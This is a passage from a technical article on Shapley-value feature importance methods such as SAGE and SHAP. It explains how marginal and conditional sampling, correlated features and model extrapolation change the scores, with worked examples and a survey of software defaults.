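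Convergence also requires both $n$ and $m$ to grow, because they control different errors. Under squared error, using $m$ draws in place of the exact average raises the expected loss by the variance of the predictions divided by $m$. In the second row of the table, the variance comes from $3A$ and equals 9, so two draws would raise the loss of 16 by 4.5 on average, and 100 draws would raise it by 0.09. More passes with $m = 2$ would not remove this bias.

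The stopping rule concerns $n$. If $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of feature $i$'s credits, its score has a standard error of about $\sigma_i/\sqrt{n}$. The algorithm stops when

$$\max_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{n}} < t\,\bigl(\max_i \hat\phi_i - \min_i \hat\phi_i\bigr),$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the estimated score and $t$ is a small number such as 0.01. The SAGE scores in the house-price example run from −1 to 9, so with $t = 0.01$ the algorithm would stop once every standard error was below 0.1. Halving $t$ requires about four times as many passes.

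The rule measures only the noise from randomly choosing cases, orderings and draws, so a run with marginal sampling can meet it even when its scores are far from the conditional ones.

### Stronger and weaker independence assumptions

Some methods that ignore the known features copy all the missing values from one real row. Their value for a coalition is exact when the known features are independent of the missing ones. Other methods draw each missing feature separately from its own column, and Covert and colleagues cite QII, an earlier Shapley method, as an example. For these methods to be exact, the missing features must also be independent of each other. Chen and colleagues suggest that copying whole rows may be more common because it makes the weaker assumption.

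The option that takes the least computation is to replace each missing feature with its mean, which requires only one model run per coalition. This also assumes that the model is linear, because a nonlinear model's prediction for the average input generally differs from its average prediction.

Suppose, for example, that a model uses the temperatures at three weather stations and predicts $(X_2 + X_3)^2$. Each temperature is measured in standard deviations from its mean. The three are jointly normal, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. If only the first is known, and $X_1 = 2$, the coalition's value depends on the filling rule:

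| How the missing temperatures are filled in | Value | Assumption needed for this coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Drawn given $X_1 = 2$ | 6 | None |
| Copied together from real rows | 3 | Known features independent of missing ones |
| Drawn separately | 2 | Missing features also independent of each other |
| Replaced by their means | 0 | Model also linear |

Given $X_1 = 2$, the sum $X_2 + X_3$ has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, so its expected square is $2^2 + 2 = 6$. Copying both values from real rows loses the information in $X_1$ but keeps the correlation between $X_2$ and $X_3$, which gives their sum a variance of 3. Drawing the two features separately reduces the variance to 2, and replacing them with their means reduces it to 0.

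When a method has to be exact for every coalition, the first two assumptions are equivalent, because both require all the features to be independent of one another.

For a linear model, the last three rules in the table always agree, because the average of a linear function depends only on the means of its inputs. Lundberg and Lee give a formula for this case, called Linear SHAP. If the model is $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, then

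$$\phi_j = w_j\bigl(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]\bigr).$$

The formula's derivation assumes that the features are independent. It still gives the exact marginal Shapley value when they are dependent, but this value generally differs from the conditional Shapley value.

### Tree SHAP's two modes

Tree SHAP is a fast version of SHAP for decision trees and ensembles of them. A tree sends each case down a series of yes-or-no splits to a leaf that holds a prediction. Tree SHAP's "interventional" mode is marginal sampling with a set of background rows. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) describes it as perturbing features without regard to their joint distribution. The results are exact for the chosen rows, because each leaf's contribution depends only on the features on the path to it. Computing time grows in proportion to the number of background rows.

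The "path-dependent" mode needs no background rows. At a split on a known feature, it follows the branch that matches the case, and at a split on a missing feature, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of training cases that went each way. Chen and colleagues class this as a biased estimate of conditional Shapley values.

The bias arises because the weights at a split reflect only the splits above it. A known feature that the tree tests further down, or on another branch, has no effect on them. Consider 100 people, of whom 45 are tall and heavy, 45 are short and light, 5 are tall and light, and 5 are short and heavy. A tree splits on height first and then splits the tall group on weight. It returns 1 for tall, heavy people and 0 for everyone else. For someone tall and heavy, the coalition values and scores are:

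| | Conditional | Interventional | Path-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value with nothing known | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Value with height known | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Value with weight known | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value with both known | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Height's score | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.475 |
| Weight's score | 0.275 | 0.275 | 0.075 |

When height is known, the path-dependent mode gives the correct conditional value, because 45 of the 50 tall people are heavy. When only weight is known, it reaches the height split first and averages the two branches equally, although 45 of the 50 heavy people are tall. Height's score is therefore more than six times weight's, even though the two features play identical roles in the data and in the predictions. If the tree had split on weight first, its predictions would be the same but the scores would be swapped.

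### Current software defaults

The SHAP Python package's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 background rows for Tree SHAP's interventional mode. Since version 0.47, the package has used this mode if the user supplies background rows and the path-dependent mode otherwise. The package can explain a tree model's loss only in the interventional mode, so averaging these loss explanations to get a global score gives the marginal version of SAGE.

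Covert and colleagues' package, sage, makes the user choose how to fill in missing features. Its GitHub page describes the conditional definition as "challenging to implement in practice", and the introductory example uses marginal sampling with 128 background rows. The package also supports a closer approximation to conditional sampling, which requires training another model.

The Python package fippy uses marginal sampling by default, and users who want conditional sampling have to supply a sampler. According to PyPI's *fippy* page, version 0.2.0 offers only one conditional sampler, which assumes the features are jointly normal. The package uses up to 500 feature orderings and stops earlier if the estimates converge.

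The R package xplainfi has separate classes for marginal and conditional SAGE. In the July 2026 manual, Burk and colleagues call marginal SAGE "the standard SAGE implementation". Marginal SAGE copies whole rows, while conditional SAGE by default uses an adversarial random forest, a tree-based model of the joint distribution. Both classes default to 10 orderings and 100 draws per case. xplainfi applies each ordering to all the test cases, whereas the original algorithm draws a new case for each ordering.

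In the 1.2.0 manual, early stopping is off by default for both classes, so a default run ends after 10 orderings even if the scores have not settled. A tutorial from mlr-org, the group behind the framework that xplainfi extends, instead describes early stopping as the default. The tutorial also warns that the choice of conditional sampler can change the results considerably and that there is little evidence to guide that choice.

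The R package shapr, which explains single predictions, has no default sampling rule, so users must name an approach when they call its main function (Norsk Regnesentral, *Package 'shapr'*, manual for version 1.1.0). Jullum and colleagues list eight approaches based on sampling, including one called "independence", and two based on regression. *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) notes that shapr can be slower than SHAP's package because shapr accounts for dependence between features.

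| Package | Default or introductory example | Conditional option |
|---|---|---|
| shap (Tree SHAP) | Marginal with background rows, path-dependent without | None that is exact |
| sage | Marginal in the introductory example | Train an additional model |
| fippy | Marginal | Supply a sampler |
| xplainfi | User chooses the class | Adversarial random forest by default |
| shapr | User must choose | Several approaches |

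### Simulators with known input distributions

Engineers who run a sensitivity analysis on a simulator often don't need to estimate the conditional distributions, because they specify the input distribution themselves. For example, they might describe a beam's width and thickness as normal variables with a given correlation. The conditional distributions then follow from a formula, and a computer can draw from them as often as needed. The slow step is running the simulator, which may take hours each time.

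*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with dependent inputs* (Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque, 2018) describes an algorithm by Song, Nelson and Staum for this setting. The algorithm uses their alternative value for a coalition $S$, the average variance that remains when all the inputs outside $S$ are known, because this is easier to estimate than the variance that $S$ explains. The sample variance of a few runs gives an unbiased estimate of the remaining variance. Estimating the explained variance requires comparing averages of runs, and noise in those averages inflates the estimate.

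The algorithm has one sampling loop inside another. For each of $m$ random orderings, it adds the inputs one at a time and estimates the value of each coalition $S$ along the way:

1. Draw $N_o$ sets of values for the inputs outside $S$.
2. For each set, hold these values fixed and draw $N_i$ sets of values for the inputs in $S$ from their conditional distribution.
3. Run the simulator on each combination, compute the variance of the $N_i$ outputs, and average these variances over the $N_o$ sets.

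The increase in value when an input joins the coalition is its credit, and its Shapley effect is the average credit over all the orderings. The empty coalition has a value of zero, and the full coalition's value is the output's total variance, which takes a separate $N_v$ runs to estimate. The total cost is

$$N_v + m(d-1)N_oN_i$$

runs. Song, Nelson and Staum recommend $N_o = 1$ and $N_i = 3$, with as many orderings as the budget allows. Each estimate is then very noisy but unbiased, and averaging over many orderings reduces the noise. With 10 inputs, 1,000 orderings and $N_v = 10{,}000$, the analysis takes 37,000 runs. For slow simulators, Benoumechiara and Elie-Dit-Cosaque replace most of these runs with predictions from a statistical model fitted to a smaller number of runs. They then estimate how much error this substitution adds.

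If the inputs are independent, there is a simpler method. Goda (2020), in *A simple algorithm for global sensitivity analysis with Shapley effects*, starts each pass with two independent input vectors, $x$ and $y$, and a random ordering. The algorithm runs the simulator on $x$, then replaces the values in $x$ with those in $y$ one at a time, running the simulator after each replacement. Write $F$ for the output at $x$, and $F^-$ and $F^+$ for the outputs just before and after input $j$ changes. The credit for input $j$ is

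$$\tfrac12(F - F^+)^2 - \tfrac12(F - F^-)^2.$$

This works because half the expected squared change in $f(x)$ when a set of inputs is replaced equals the variance that remains when all the other inputs are known. Within a pass, the credits add up to $\tfrac12(f(x) - f(y))^2$, whose average is the variance of the output.

For the house-price model, let $x$ have $A = H = 1$ and let $y$ have $A = 0$ and $H = -1$. The output starts at 4, falls to 1 when the floor area changes to its value in $y$, and then falls to −1 when the house number changes too. Floor area gets a credit of $\tfrac12(3^2) = 4.5$, and the house number gets $\tfrac12(5^2) - \tfrac12(3^2) = 8$. These credits are far from the true Shapley effects of 9 and 1, but their averages over many passes approach those values.

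Each pass takes $d + 1$ runs, so $N$ passes take $(d+1)N$. Estimating the same credits separately for each input would take $3dN$. Goda compared the method with Song, Nelson and Staum's algorithm on a standard test function with 10 inputs, using almost the same number of runs for both, and the method's squared error was about a tenth as large. Successive outputs in a pass share most of their inputs, so much of the noise cancels when the method takes their difference.

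The method relies on independence because it mixes values from two unrelated input vectors, as marginal sampling does. Goda's version for dependent inputs redraws the replaced values at each step from their distribution given the unchanged inputs. This version is still unbiased and takes $(d+1)N$ runs, but successive steps no longer share replacement values, so their noise may not cancel. Goda leaves open how large the resulting variance is.

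The sage package also computes Shapley effects when the user supplies no outcomes. With marginal sampling, as in the introductory example, these scores match the definition used in sensitivity analysis only when the features are independent.

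## How do correlated features change the scores?

The gap between marginal and conditional scores depends on the model and on how strongly its features are correlated. For a linear model with two features, both sets of scores have short formulas that show how they divide credit between the features.

### Two correlated features

Let $f(x) = b_1x_1 + b_2x_2$. The features are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is $r$. The loss is squared error, and the outcome is the model's own output, $Y = f(X)$. The full model then has no error, so the total to divide is the variance of the output:

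$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = b_1^2 + b_2^2 + 2r\,b_1b_2.$$

Suppose only $x_1$ is known. Marginal sampling draws $x_2$ from its overall distribution, which has mean 0, so the average prediction is $b_1x_1$. The error is $b_2x_2$ and the loss is $b_2^2$. The values of the two single-feature coalitions are therefore

$$v(1) = b_1^2 + 2r\,b_1b_2, \qquad v(2) = b_2^2 + 2r\,b_1b_2.$$

Feature 1 adds $v(1)$ when it comes first and $\mathrm{Var}(f) - v(2) = b_1^2$ when it comes second. Its score is the average of the two:

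$$\phi_1^{\text{marginal}} = b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2.$$

Under conditional sampling, $x_2$ has mean $r x_1$ and variance $1 - r^2$ once $x_1$ is known. The average prediction is $(b_1 + r b_2)x_1$ and the loss is $b_2^2(1 - r^2)$. Feature 1 now adds $(b_1 + r b_2)^2$ when it comes first and $b_1^2(1 - r^2)$ when it comes second, so

$$\phi_1^{\text{conditional}} = b_1^2 + r\,b_1b_2 - \frac{r^2}{2}\bigl(b_1^2 - b_2^2\bigr).$$

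Swapping the subscripts gives the scores of feature 2. Iooss and Prieur derive the same conditional formula for Shapley effects.

Correlation enters these formulas in two ways. It changes the total by $2r\,b_1b_2$, and both versions split that amount equally. Conditional sampling also moves $r^2(b_1^2 - b_2^2)/2$ from the feature with the larger coefficient to the other one. The transfer is zero if the coefficients are the same size. It grows with the square of the correlation, so weak correlations matter little: if the model ignores $x_2$, a correlation of 0.3 moves less than 5% of the credit. (If the features have different variances, each coefficient must first be multiplied by its feature's standard deviation.)

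For example, let $x_1$ be an applicant's income and $x_2$ their years of education, both standardised, with a correlation of 0.8. A lender's model is $f = 2x_1$, which does not use education.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Income | 4 | 4 |
| Education | 0 | 2.56 |
| Both | 4 | 4 |

The marginal scores are 4 for income and 0 for education, and the conditional scores are 2.72 and 1.28, values that Gnasso also recovers in a simulation. Education has a nonzero conditional score only because it helps to predict income, and hence the model's output, when it is added before income.

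The next table gives the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ at other correlations, for this model and for one that uses both features.

| Correlation | $2x_1$, marginal | $2x_1$, conditional | $2x_1 + x_2$, marginal | $2x_1 + x_2$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
| 0.5 | 4, 0 | 3.5, 0.5 | 5, 2 | 4.625, 2.375 |
| 0.8 | 4, 0 | 2.72, 1.28 | 5.6, 2.6 | 4.64, 3.56 |
| 0.95 | 4, 0 | 2.195, 1.805 | 5.9, 2.9 | 4.546, 4.254 |

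As the correlation approaches 1, the conditional scores of the two features become equal, whatever the coefficients.

Marginal scores can be negative even when the model predicts its outcome perfectly. If $f = 2x_1 - x_2$ and the correlation is 0.8, the marginal scores are 2.4 and −0.6. When only $x_2$ is known, marginal sampling predicts $-x_2$. But people with a high $x_2$ usually have a high $x_1$ too, so the average output given $x_2$ is $0.6x_2$. The prediction therefore has the wrong sign, and the loss rises from 1.8 with no features known to 4. The conditional scores are 1.44 and 0.36.

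### The same shift in mean absolute SHAP

Mean absolute SHAP ignores the loss, but it shifts in the same direction. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the local conditional scores for the two-feature model:

$$\phi_1(x) = b_1x_1 + \frac{r}{2}(b_2x_1 - b_1x_2), \qquad \phi_2(x) = b_2x_2 + \frac{r}{2}(b_1x_2 - b_2x_1).$$

In the lending example, the conditional Shapley values are $2x_1 - 0.8x_2$ for income and $0.8x_2$ for education. Their average absolute values are about 1.15 and 0.64, compared with 1.60 and 0 under marginal sampling. The sum rises from 1.60 to 1.79, which can happen because mean absolute SHAP values don't have a fixed total.

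Rozenfeld finds the terms with $r/2$ difficult to interpret, but an example makes them clearer. Suppose an applicant has an average income and an education one standard deviation above the mean. The model predicts 0, its average output, and both marginal scores are 0. The conditional scores are −0.8 for income and +0.8 for education. If we know only the education, we expect a high income and an output of 1.6. Learning the income then brings the expected output back to 0. Each score is half of the change from that feature, because the scores average over both orders, and neither feature changes the expected output when income comes first.

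### Duplicate features

Suppose a dataset records height twice, in centimetres and in inches. After standardisation the two columns are identical, so $x_1 = x_2$. Consider the models

$$f(x) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2),$$

where $c$ can be any number. They all make the same predictions on the data, because the bracket is always zero. Setting $b_1 = 1 + c$, $b_2 = -c$ and $r = 1$ in the formulas above gives marginal scores of $1 + c$ and $-c$, and conditional scores of $\tfrac12$ and $\tfrac12$.

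| $c$ | Model | Marginal scores | Conditional scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −0.5 | $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| −1 | $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| 9 | $10x_1 - 9x_2$ | 10, −9 | 0.5, 0.5 |

No amount of data from this source can determine $c$, so its value depends on the training algorithm. Ridge regression, for instance, penalises the sum of squared coefficients, so it would give $c = -0.5$. Mean absolute SHAP with marginal sampling also depends on $c$. In the last row its scores are 7.98 and 7.18, although predictions differ from their mean by only 0.80 on average.

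The marginal scores describe a real difference between the models. If a clerk mistypes the height in centimetres but not in inches, the last model's prediction changes ten times as much as the first model's. Conditional scores cannot show this because they depend only on the models' predictions when the two columns agree. Marginal sampling also tests a model on rows where the two heights disagree, and a nonlinear model may behave much more erratically there than these linear ones.

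Exact copies are unusual, but near copies give similar results. With a correlation of 0.99, the difference between the outputs of the models $x_1$ and $2x_1 - x_2$ has a standard deviation of only 0.14. The marginal scores are 1 and 0 for the first model and 2.02 and −0.98 for the second. The conditional scores hardly change, from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.55 and 0.49.

### Linear models with many features

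The marginal formula extends to any number of features and any joint distribution with finite variances. When the features in $S$ are known, the error of a linear model is the sum of the missing features' contributions, $\sum_{j \notin S} b_jX_j$, minus its mean. The loss is the variance of that sum.

In finance, the corresponding problem is to divide the variance of a portfolio's return among its assets. Colini-Baldeschi, Scarsini and Vaccari (2016), in *Variance Allocation and Shapley Value*, solve it for any dependent variables $Z_1, \dots, Z_p$. When $Z_i$ joins a group, the variance of the group's sum grows by

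$$\mathrm{Var}(Z_i) + 2\sum_{j \text{ in group}} \mathrm{Cov}(Z_i, Z_j).$$

Every other variable comes before $Z_i$ in half of all orders, which cancels the factor of 2. The Shapley value of $Z_i$ is therefore its covariance with the whole sum. Setting $Z_i = b_iX_i$ gives the marginal score

$$\phi_i = b_i\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(X_i, f(X)\bigr).$$

The finance problem uses the variance of the group that has arrived, while here the variance is that of the features still missing. The scores are the same either way, as they are with the two value functions for Shapley effects.

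In a portfolio, an asset that offsets the risk of the others gets a negative share. If two assets have returns $X_1$ and $-2X_1$, where $X_1$ has variance 1, the total variance is 1 and the shares are −1 and 2. *Portfolio risk allocation through Shapley value* (2021) uses the same covariance formula but reports no known closed form for dividing the standard deviation. The same difficulty arises for a model if the value function uses root mean squared error instead of mean squared error.

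If the outcome is a real one and not the model's own output, the marginal score becomes

$$\phi_i = b_i\bigl[2\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Y) - \mathrm{Cov}(X_i, f(X))\bigr].$$

In the earlier house-price example, the house number had a coefficient of 1, no covariance with the price and a covariance of 1 with the prediction. The formula gives −1, which matches its SAGE score.

Least-squares regression makes the two covariances equal, because its errors are uncorrelated with the features. The score is then $b_i\,\mathrm{Cov}(X_i, Y)$. Dividing it by the variance of $Y$ gives the feature's standardised coefficient times its correlation with the outcome, a measure that statisticians have argued over for decades. According to Grömping's *Variable importance in regression models* (2015), Hoffman proposed the measure, and Pratt defended it with a set of axioms that no other measure satisfies. Its values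 add up to $R^2$, but many statisticians, including Grömping, reject it because it can be negative. Its current advocates treat a negative value as a sign of something unusual that should be investigated before drawing conclusions about importance.

The marginal score can also be zero for a feature that the model uses. With a correlation of 0.8 between the features and $f = 2x_1 - 1.6x_2$, the direct effect of $x_2$ on the output exactly offsets its association with the output through $x_1$, so the covariance of $x_2$ with the output is 0. The marginal score of $x_2$ is therefore also 0, while its conditional score is 0.46.

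Conditional scores also have a counterpart in regression called LMG, after Lindeman, Merenda and Gold. Like Lipovetsky and Conklin's method, LMG averages the gains in $R^2$ over all orders of adding the features. Acemoglu, Kleiber and Urban (2026), in *Variable Importance in Generalized Linear Models*, trace it to a 1980 book and describe how researchers in several fields rediscovered it under other names. Stufken pointed out its connection to the Shapley value in 1992. When the features are jointly normal, averaging a least-squares model over its missing features gives the best linear prediction from the known ones, so the conditional scores divided by the variance of $Y$ equal the LMG shares.

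*On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) gives the conditional scores of a linear model with any number of jointly normal features. With $w(S)$ for the Shapley weights, they are

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} w(S)\,\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\bigl(X_i, f(X) \mid X_S\bigr)^2}{\mathrm{Var}(X_i \mid X_S)}.$$

Each term is the extra variance that $X_i$ explains once the features in $S$ are known, so no score can be negative. With 20 features, each score is a sum of 524,288 terms, while a marginal score needs only one covariance.

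Regression researchers face the same choice as users of SAGE. LMG, which is never negative, can credit a feature whose coefficient is zero. Pratt's measure gives such a feature zero but can be negative for others. Feldman's PMVD is the only decomposition of $R^2$ Grömping knows of that avoids both problems. Like LMG, it averages over the orders in which features enter the model, but it weights those orders unequally, so it is not a Shapley value.

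Marginal and conditional scores also differ when an analyst merges features. Colini-Baldeschi and his co-authors show that the share of a merged group of assets is the sum of its members' shares. For a linear model with squared error, the same is true of marginal scores but not of conditional scores. For example, three identical copies of a feature have conditional scores of one third each, but if the analyst merges two of them, the merged feature and the remaining copy each score one half.

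### Effects on uncorrelated features

When a model contains interactions, correlation can change the conditional score of a feature that is independent of all the others. Take $f = X_1 + X_2X_3$ again, with standard normal features. When all three are independent, the scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.5. Now let $X_1$ and $X_3$ have a correlation of $r$, and keep $X_2$ independent of both. The marginal scores stay the same, but Iooss and Prieur's formulas give conditional scores of

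$$1 - \frac{r^2}{3}, \qquad \frac12 + \frac{r^2}{6}, \qquad \frac12 + \frac{r^2}{6}.$$

With $r = 0.8$, these are about 0.79, 0.61 and 0.61. The score of $X_2$ rises because $X_1$ now carries some information about $X_3$. If $X_1$ is known, learning $X_2$ helps predict the product $X_2X_3$, which it could not do when $X_1$ and $X_3$ were independent.

### Properties of the two versions of SAGE

The examples so far use simple models, but several of the differences hold in general. Covert and colleagues list the properties of conditional SAGE and explain which ones change under marginal sampling.

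| Property | Conditional SAGE | Marginal SAGE |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the scores | Reduction in loss from all the features | The same |
| Two features that determine each other | Always equal scores | Scores can differ |
| Unused feature | Can have a nonzero score | Always zero |
| Best possible model, with cross-entropy or squared error | Scores measure information about the outcome and are never negative | No such link, and scores can be negative |
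| Re-expressing a feature, such as taking logarithms | No effect | No effect |
| Average of the local scores for the loss | Yes | Yes, if the local scores also use marginal sampling |

The second row follows from symmetry. Under conditional sampling, knowing one of two duplicates is the same as knowing the other, so they add the same amount to every coalition. Covert and colleagues state that features with any deterministic relationship get equal scores, but this is guaranteed only if each feature determines the other. If $x_2 = x_1^2$, then $x_1$ determines $x_2$, but $x_2$ does not determine the sign of $x_1$, so their scores can differ.

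An unused feature is guaranteed a conditional score of zero only if it adds no information about the model's output, whichever other features are already known. Correlation with a used feature usually breaks this condition. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) traces the problem to the empty coalition, where no other feature is known. A correlated feature reduces the loss there, and the Shapley average includes that reduction. Marginal SAGE gives such a feature a score of zero, but this can also be misleading. Covert and colleagues note that race may score zero in a model that relies on postcodes correlated with race.

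Marginal SAGE values are no longer tied to the information that features carry about the target, because marginal sampling can make even the best possible model predict poorly, as it did with the model $2x_1 - x_2$.

Re-expressing a feature doesn't change the scores as long as the model's predictions stay the same. For example, a model of gene activity gets the same scores whether its inputs are counts or their logarithms. Both versions of the scores therefore avoid the problem with zero baselines, where recoding gender changed its score.

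### BMI in a model of mortality

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) use real health data to show the effect of an unused feature. They predicted who would die within five years, using records of 25,535 people collected between 1999 and 2014 by the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). Their linear model used age, income relative to the poverty line, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index (BMI), which is weight divided by the square of height. The model was moderately accurate. Given one person who died and one who survived, it assigned the higher risk to the person who died about 77% of the time.

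They then computed local SHAP values in three ways. Marginal sampling gave BMI a score of zero for everyone. Conditional sampling with only the model's four inputs gave scores similar to the marginal ones, with small differences due to the correlations among those inputs. Conditional sampling with BMI added to the features gave BMI credit and gave the other features relatively lower scores.

To compute the conditional scores, the researchers treated the five features as jointly normal, which is only an approximation for variables such as income. With a linear model, the scores depend only on the average of each missing feature given the known ones, so the approximation matters mainly where those averages aren't linear in the known features. It cannot explain why the other scores fell when BMI was added, because the four-feature analysis used the same approximation. The two analyses also used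 the same model and people, and differed only in the list of features.

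## What happens when a model is evaluated on feature combinations that never occur?

A linear model uses the same coefficients everywhere, so they determine its output for a person who is 193 cm tall and weighs 50 kg, even if the data contain nobody like that. Tree ensembles and neural networks are more flexible. Training fits them to the rows in the dataset but does little to control their output far from those rows. Making predictions there is called extrapolation. Marginal sampling makes a model extrapolate whenever it combines values of the known features from one row with values of the missing features from another and the result is far from every row in the dataset.

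Some of the joined rows are rare, and others are impossible. Rozenfeld gives the example of someone under 16 with a driver's licence. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, consider a feature calculated from two others, $X_3 = X_1X_2$. If a case has $X_1 = 2$ and $X_2 = 3$, then $X_3$ must be 6, but marginal sampling replaces it with the product from some other row, which might be −1. When the features are continuous, almost every draw breaks the equation, so the scores depend on the model's outputs for inputs unlike any in its training data.

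### Shuffling correlated features

The best-known account of the problem concerns permutation importance, the older method that shuffles one feature at a time. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, point out that shuffling pregnancy status in a dataset that also records gender produces pregnant men as often as pregnant women. (A later version, with Zhou as a third author, has the title *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*.)

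They tested the effect on simulated data with a known answer:

$$y = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5 + 0x_6 + 0.5x_7 + 0.8x_8 + 1.2x_9 + 1.5x_{10} + \text{noise}.$$

Every feature is uniform between 0 and 1, and all are independent except $x_1$ and $x_2$, whose correlation is either 0 or 0.9. Hooker and Mentch generated 2,000 rows, trained a random forest, a neural network and a linear regression on them, and repeated this 50 times. With no correlation, the features ranked in the order of their coefficients for all three models. With a correlation of 0.9, $x_1$ and $x_2$ ranked above $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$ in the forests and networks, although all five have the same coefficient, and often above $x_9$, which has a larger one. The order was still correct for the linear regression.

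The linear result shows that shuffling alone doesn't cause the error. For a linear model with squared error, the permutation importance of feature $j$ is $2b_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(X_j)$ per row, whatever its correlation with the other features. The ranking was wrong only when a flexible model was fit to correlated features. In a variant where $x_1$ and $x_2$ had coefficients of 0.8, their average rank fell toward the correct one as the dataset grew to 5,000 rows, but never reached it at high correlations.

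A smaller simulation shows how a forest goes wrong. The outcome is $x_1$ plus noise, and $x_2$ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Shuffling $x_2$ can produce a row with a high $x_1$ and a low $x_2$, far from any training row. Each tree still assigns this row to a leaf and predicts the average outcome of the training rows there. That average is high if the tree separated the leaf by splitting on $x_1$, and low if it split on $x_2$, which works almost as well on the training data. The forest averages its trees, so its prediction for such a row depends on $x_2$, and shuffling $x_2$ raises the loss. Neural networks go wrong differently. Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on such data and found that the networks' predictions disagreed more the farther the inputs were from the data.

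The choice of method also matters on real data. In a dataset of hourly bike rentals with 14 features, a random forest's built-in permutation importance ranked temperature high. When Hooker and Mentch shuffled each feature and then trained a new forest before measuring the loss, temperature appeared quite unimportant. Retraining avoids extrapolation, but it also changes what the importance score measures, because a new forest can use other features in place of temperature.

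Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues repeated the ten-feature simulation with their own models in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026). Their forest again gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ too much importance. But their neural network, which explained about 99% of the variance, gave the two features nearly the same scores with correlation as without it. A flexible model can therefore extrapolate well, at least when the true function is this simple.

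The paper compares the results with a conditional version of permutation importance, whose true value for $x_1$ falls from 0.167 to 0.033 when the correlation rises to 0.9. By that standard, even the linear model's score is five times as high as it should be. But most of this gap comes from the difference between marginal and conditional importance. The linear model predicts almost perfectly for shuffled rows too, and 0.167 is the correct marginal importance. Only the forest's excess over 0.167 comes from extrapolation.

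### From shuffling to Shapley values

Kumar and colleagues apply the same argument to Shapley values. Shuffling one feature corresponds to a coalition in which all the other features are known. This coalition has a weight of $1/p$ in a Shapley average over $p$ features, but most of the other coalitions also combine values from different rows. With 10 features, each ordering passes through 11 coalitions, and only the empty and full ones are sure to use intact rows.

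SAGE averages predictions before computing the loss, which cancels some of a neural network's random fluctuations but not a random forest's systematic error. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are almost identical and half the trees split on each one, the forest behaves roughly like $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ away from the data. Marginal SAGE then gives the two features equal credit, even if only $x_1$ affects the outcome.

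### Different models with the same predictions

So far, we could compare a model's extrapolation with a true function, but there may be no such function for impossible inputs, because no observation could ever show the correct output.

Frye and colleagues make this precise. Suppose that a few hidden quantities, $d$ of them, determine $n$ features, apart from a little noise. The features then satisfy $n - d$ equations, such as $x_3 - x_1x_2 = 0$. The left-hand side is zero for real rows, so adding a multiple of it to the model's formula doesn't change the output for them. It does change the output for joined rows, and this changes the marginal scores, as happened with the models of height in centimetres and inches. Conditional scores are the same for all such models.

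*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by examining whether an explanation narrows down what the model could be. Marginal SHAP values do this when the data cover a whole grid, but they may not when the data lie only along the grid's diagonal, because functions with the same predictions on the diagonal can have very different SHAP values.

Frye and colleagues also trained a neural network on census records of about 49,000 Americans to predict from 13 features who earned more than $50,000 a year. A second network made the same prediction as the first in 98.5% of cases and was equally accurate on test data, yet its marginal global score for sex was zero. The conditional scores were similar for both networks. An auditor therefore can't conclude from a zero marginal score that a model treats men and women alike.

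### Wrong explanations of outliers

To count how often marginal explanations are wrong, Frye and colleagues generated data for which the right explanation was known. The data had 10,000 rows and 20 features. In 99% of the rows, all 20 features were noisy readings of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, in which the first five features were readings of the opposite value. An isolation forest, a tree-based method for finding unusual rows, separated the outliers from the other rows perfectly.

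The first five features determine whether a row is an outlier, so Frye and colleagues counted an explanation as wrong unless those features had the five largest local scores. They knew the distributions that had produced the data and could sample from them directly, so errors in estimating the dependence between features did not affect the results. About a quarter of the marginal explanations were wrong when the noise was smallest (a standard deviation of 0.01), and about two thirds were wrong at 0.15. Conditional explanations had a far lower error rate at every noise level.

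Marginal sampling fails here because it creates outliers. Suppose features 6 to 10 are known and all equal 0. About half the background rows contain only ones, so about half the joined rows contain five zeros and fifteen ones. The forest correctly scores these rows as unusual, even though none of the known features is unusual in the original row. This is a hard test for marginal sampling because the model's whole task is to detect broken correlations.

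### Negative scores for informative features

Frye and colleagues found a similar problem with global scores in a dataset with two binary features. They suggest thinking of the features as disease severity and treatment intensity, and of the outcome as death. Severe cases usually get intense treatment, so patients who get it die more often overall, but slightly less often than equally ill patients who don't.

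The following numbers have the same pattern:

| Disease | Treatment | Share of patients | Risk of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Light | 45% | 0.3 |
| Mild | Intense | 5% | 0.2 |
| Severe | Light | 5% | 0.8 |
| Severe | Intense | 45% | 0.7 |

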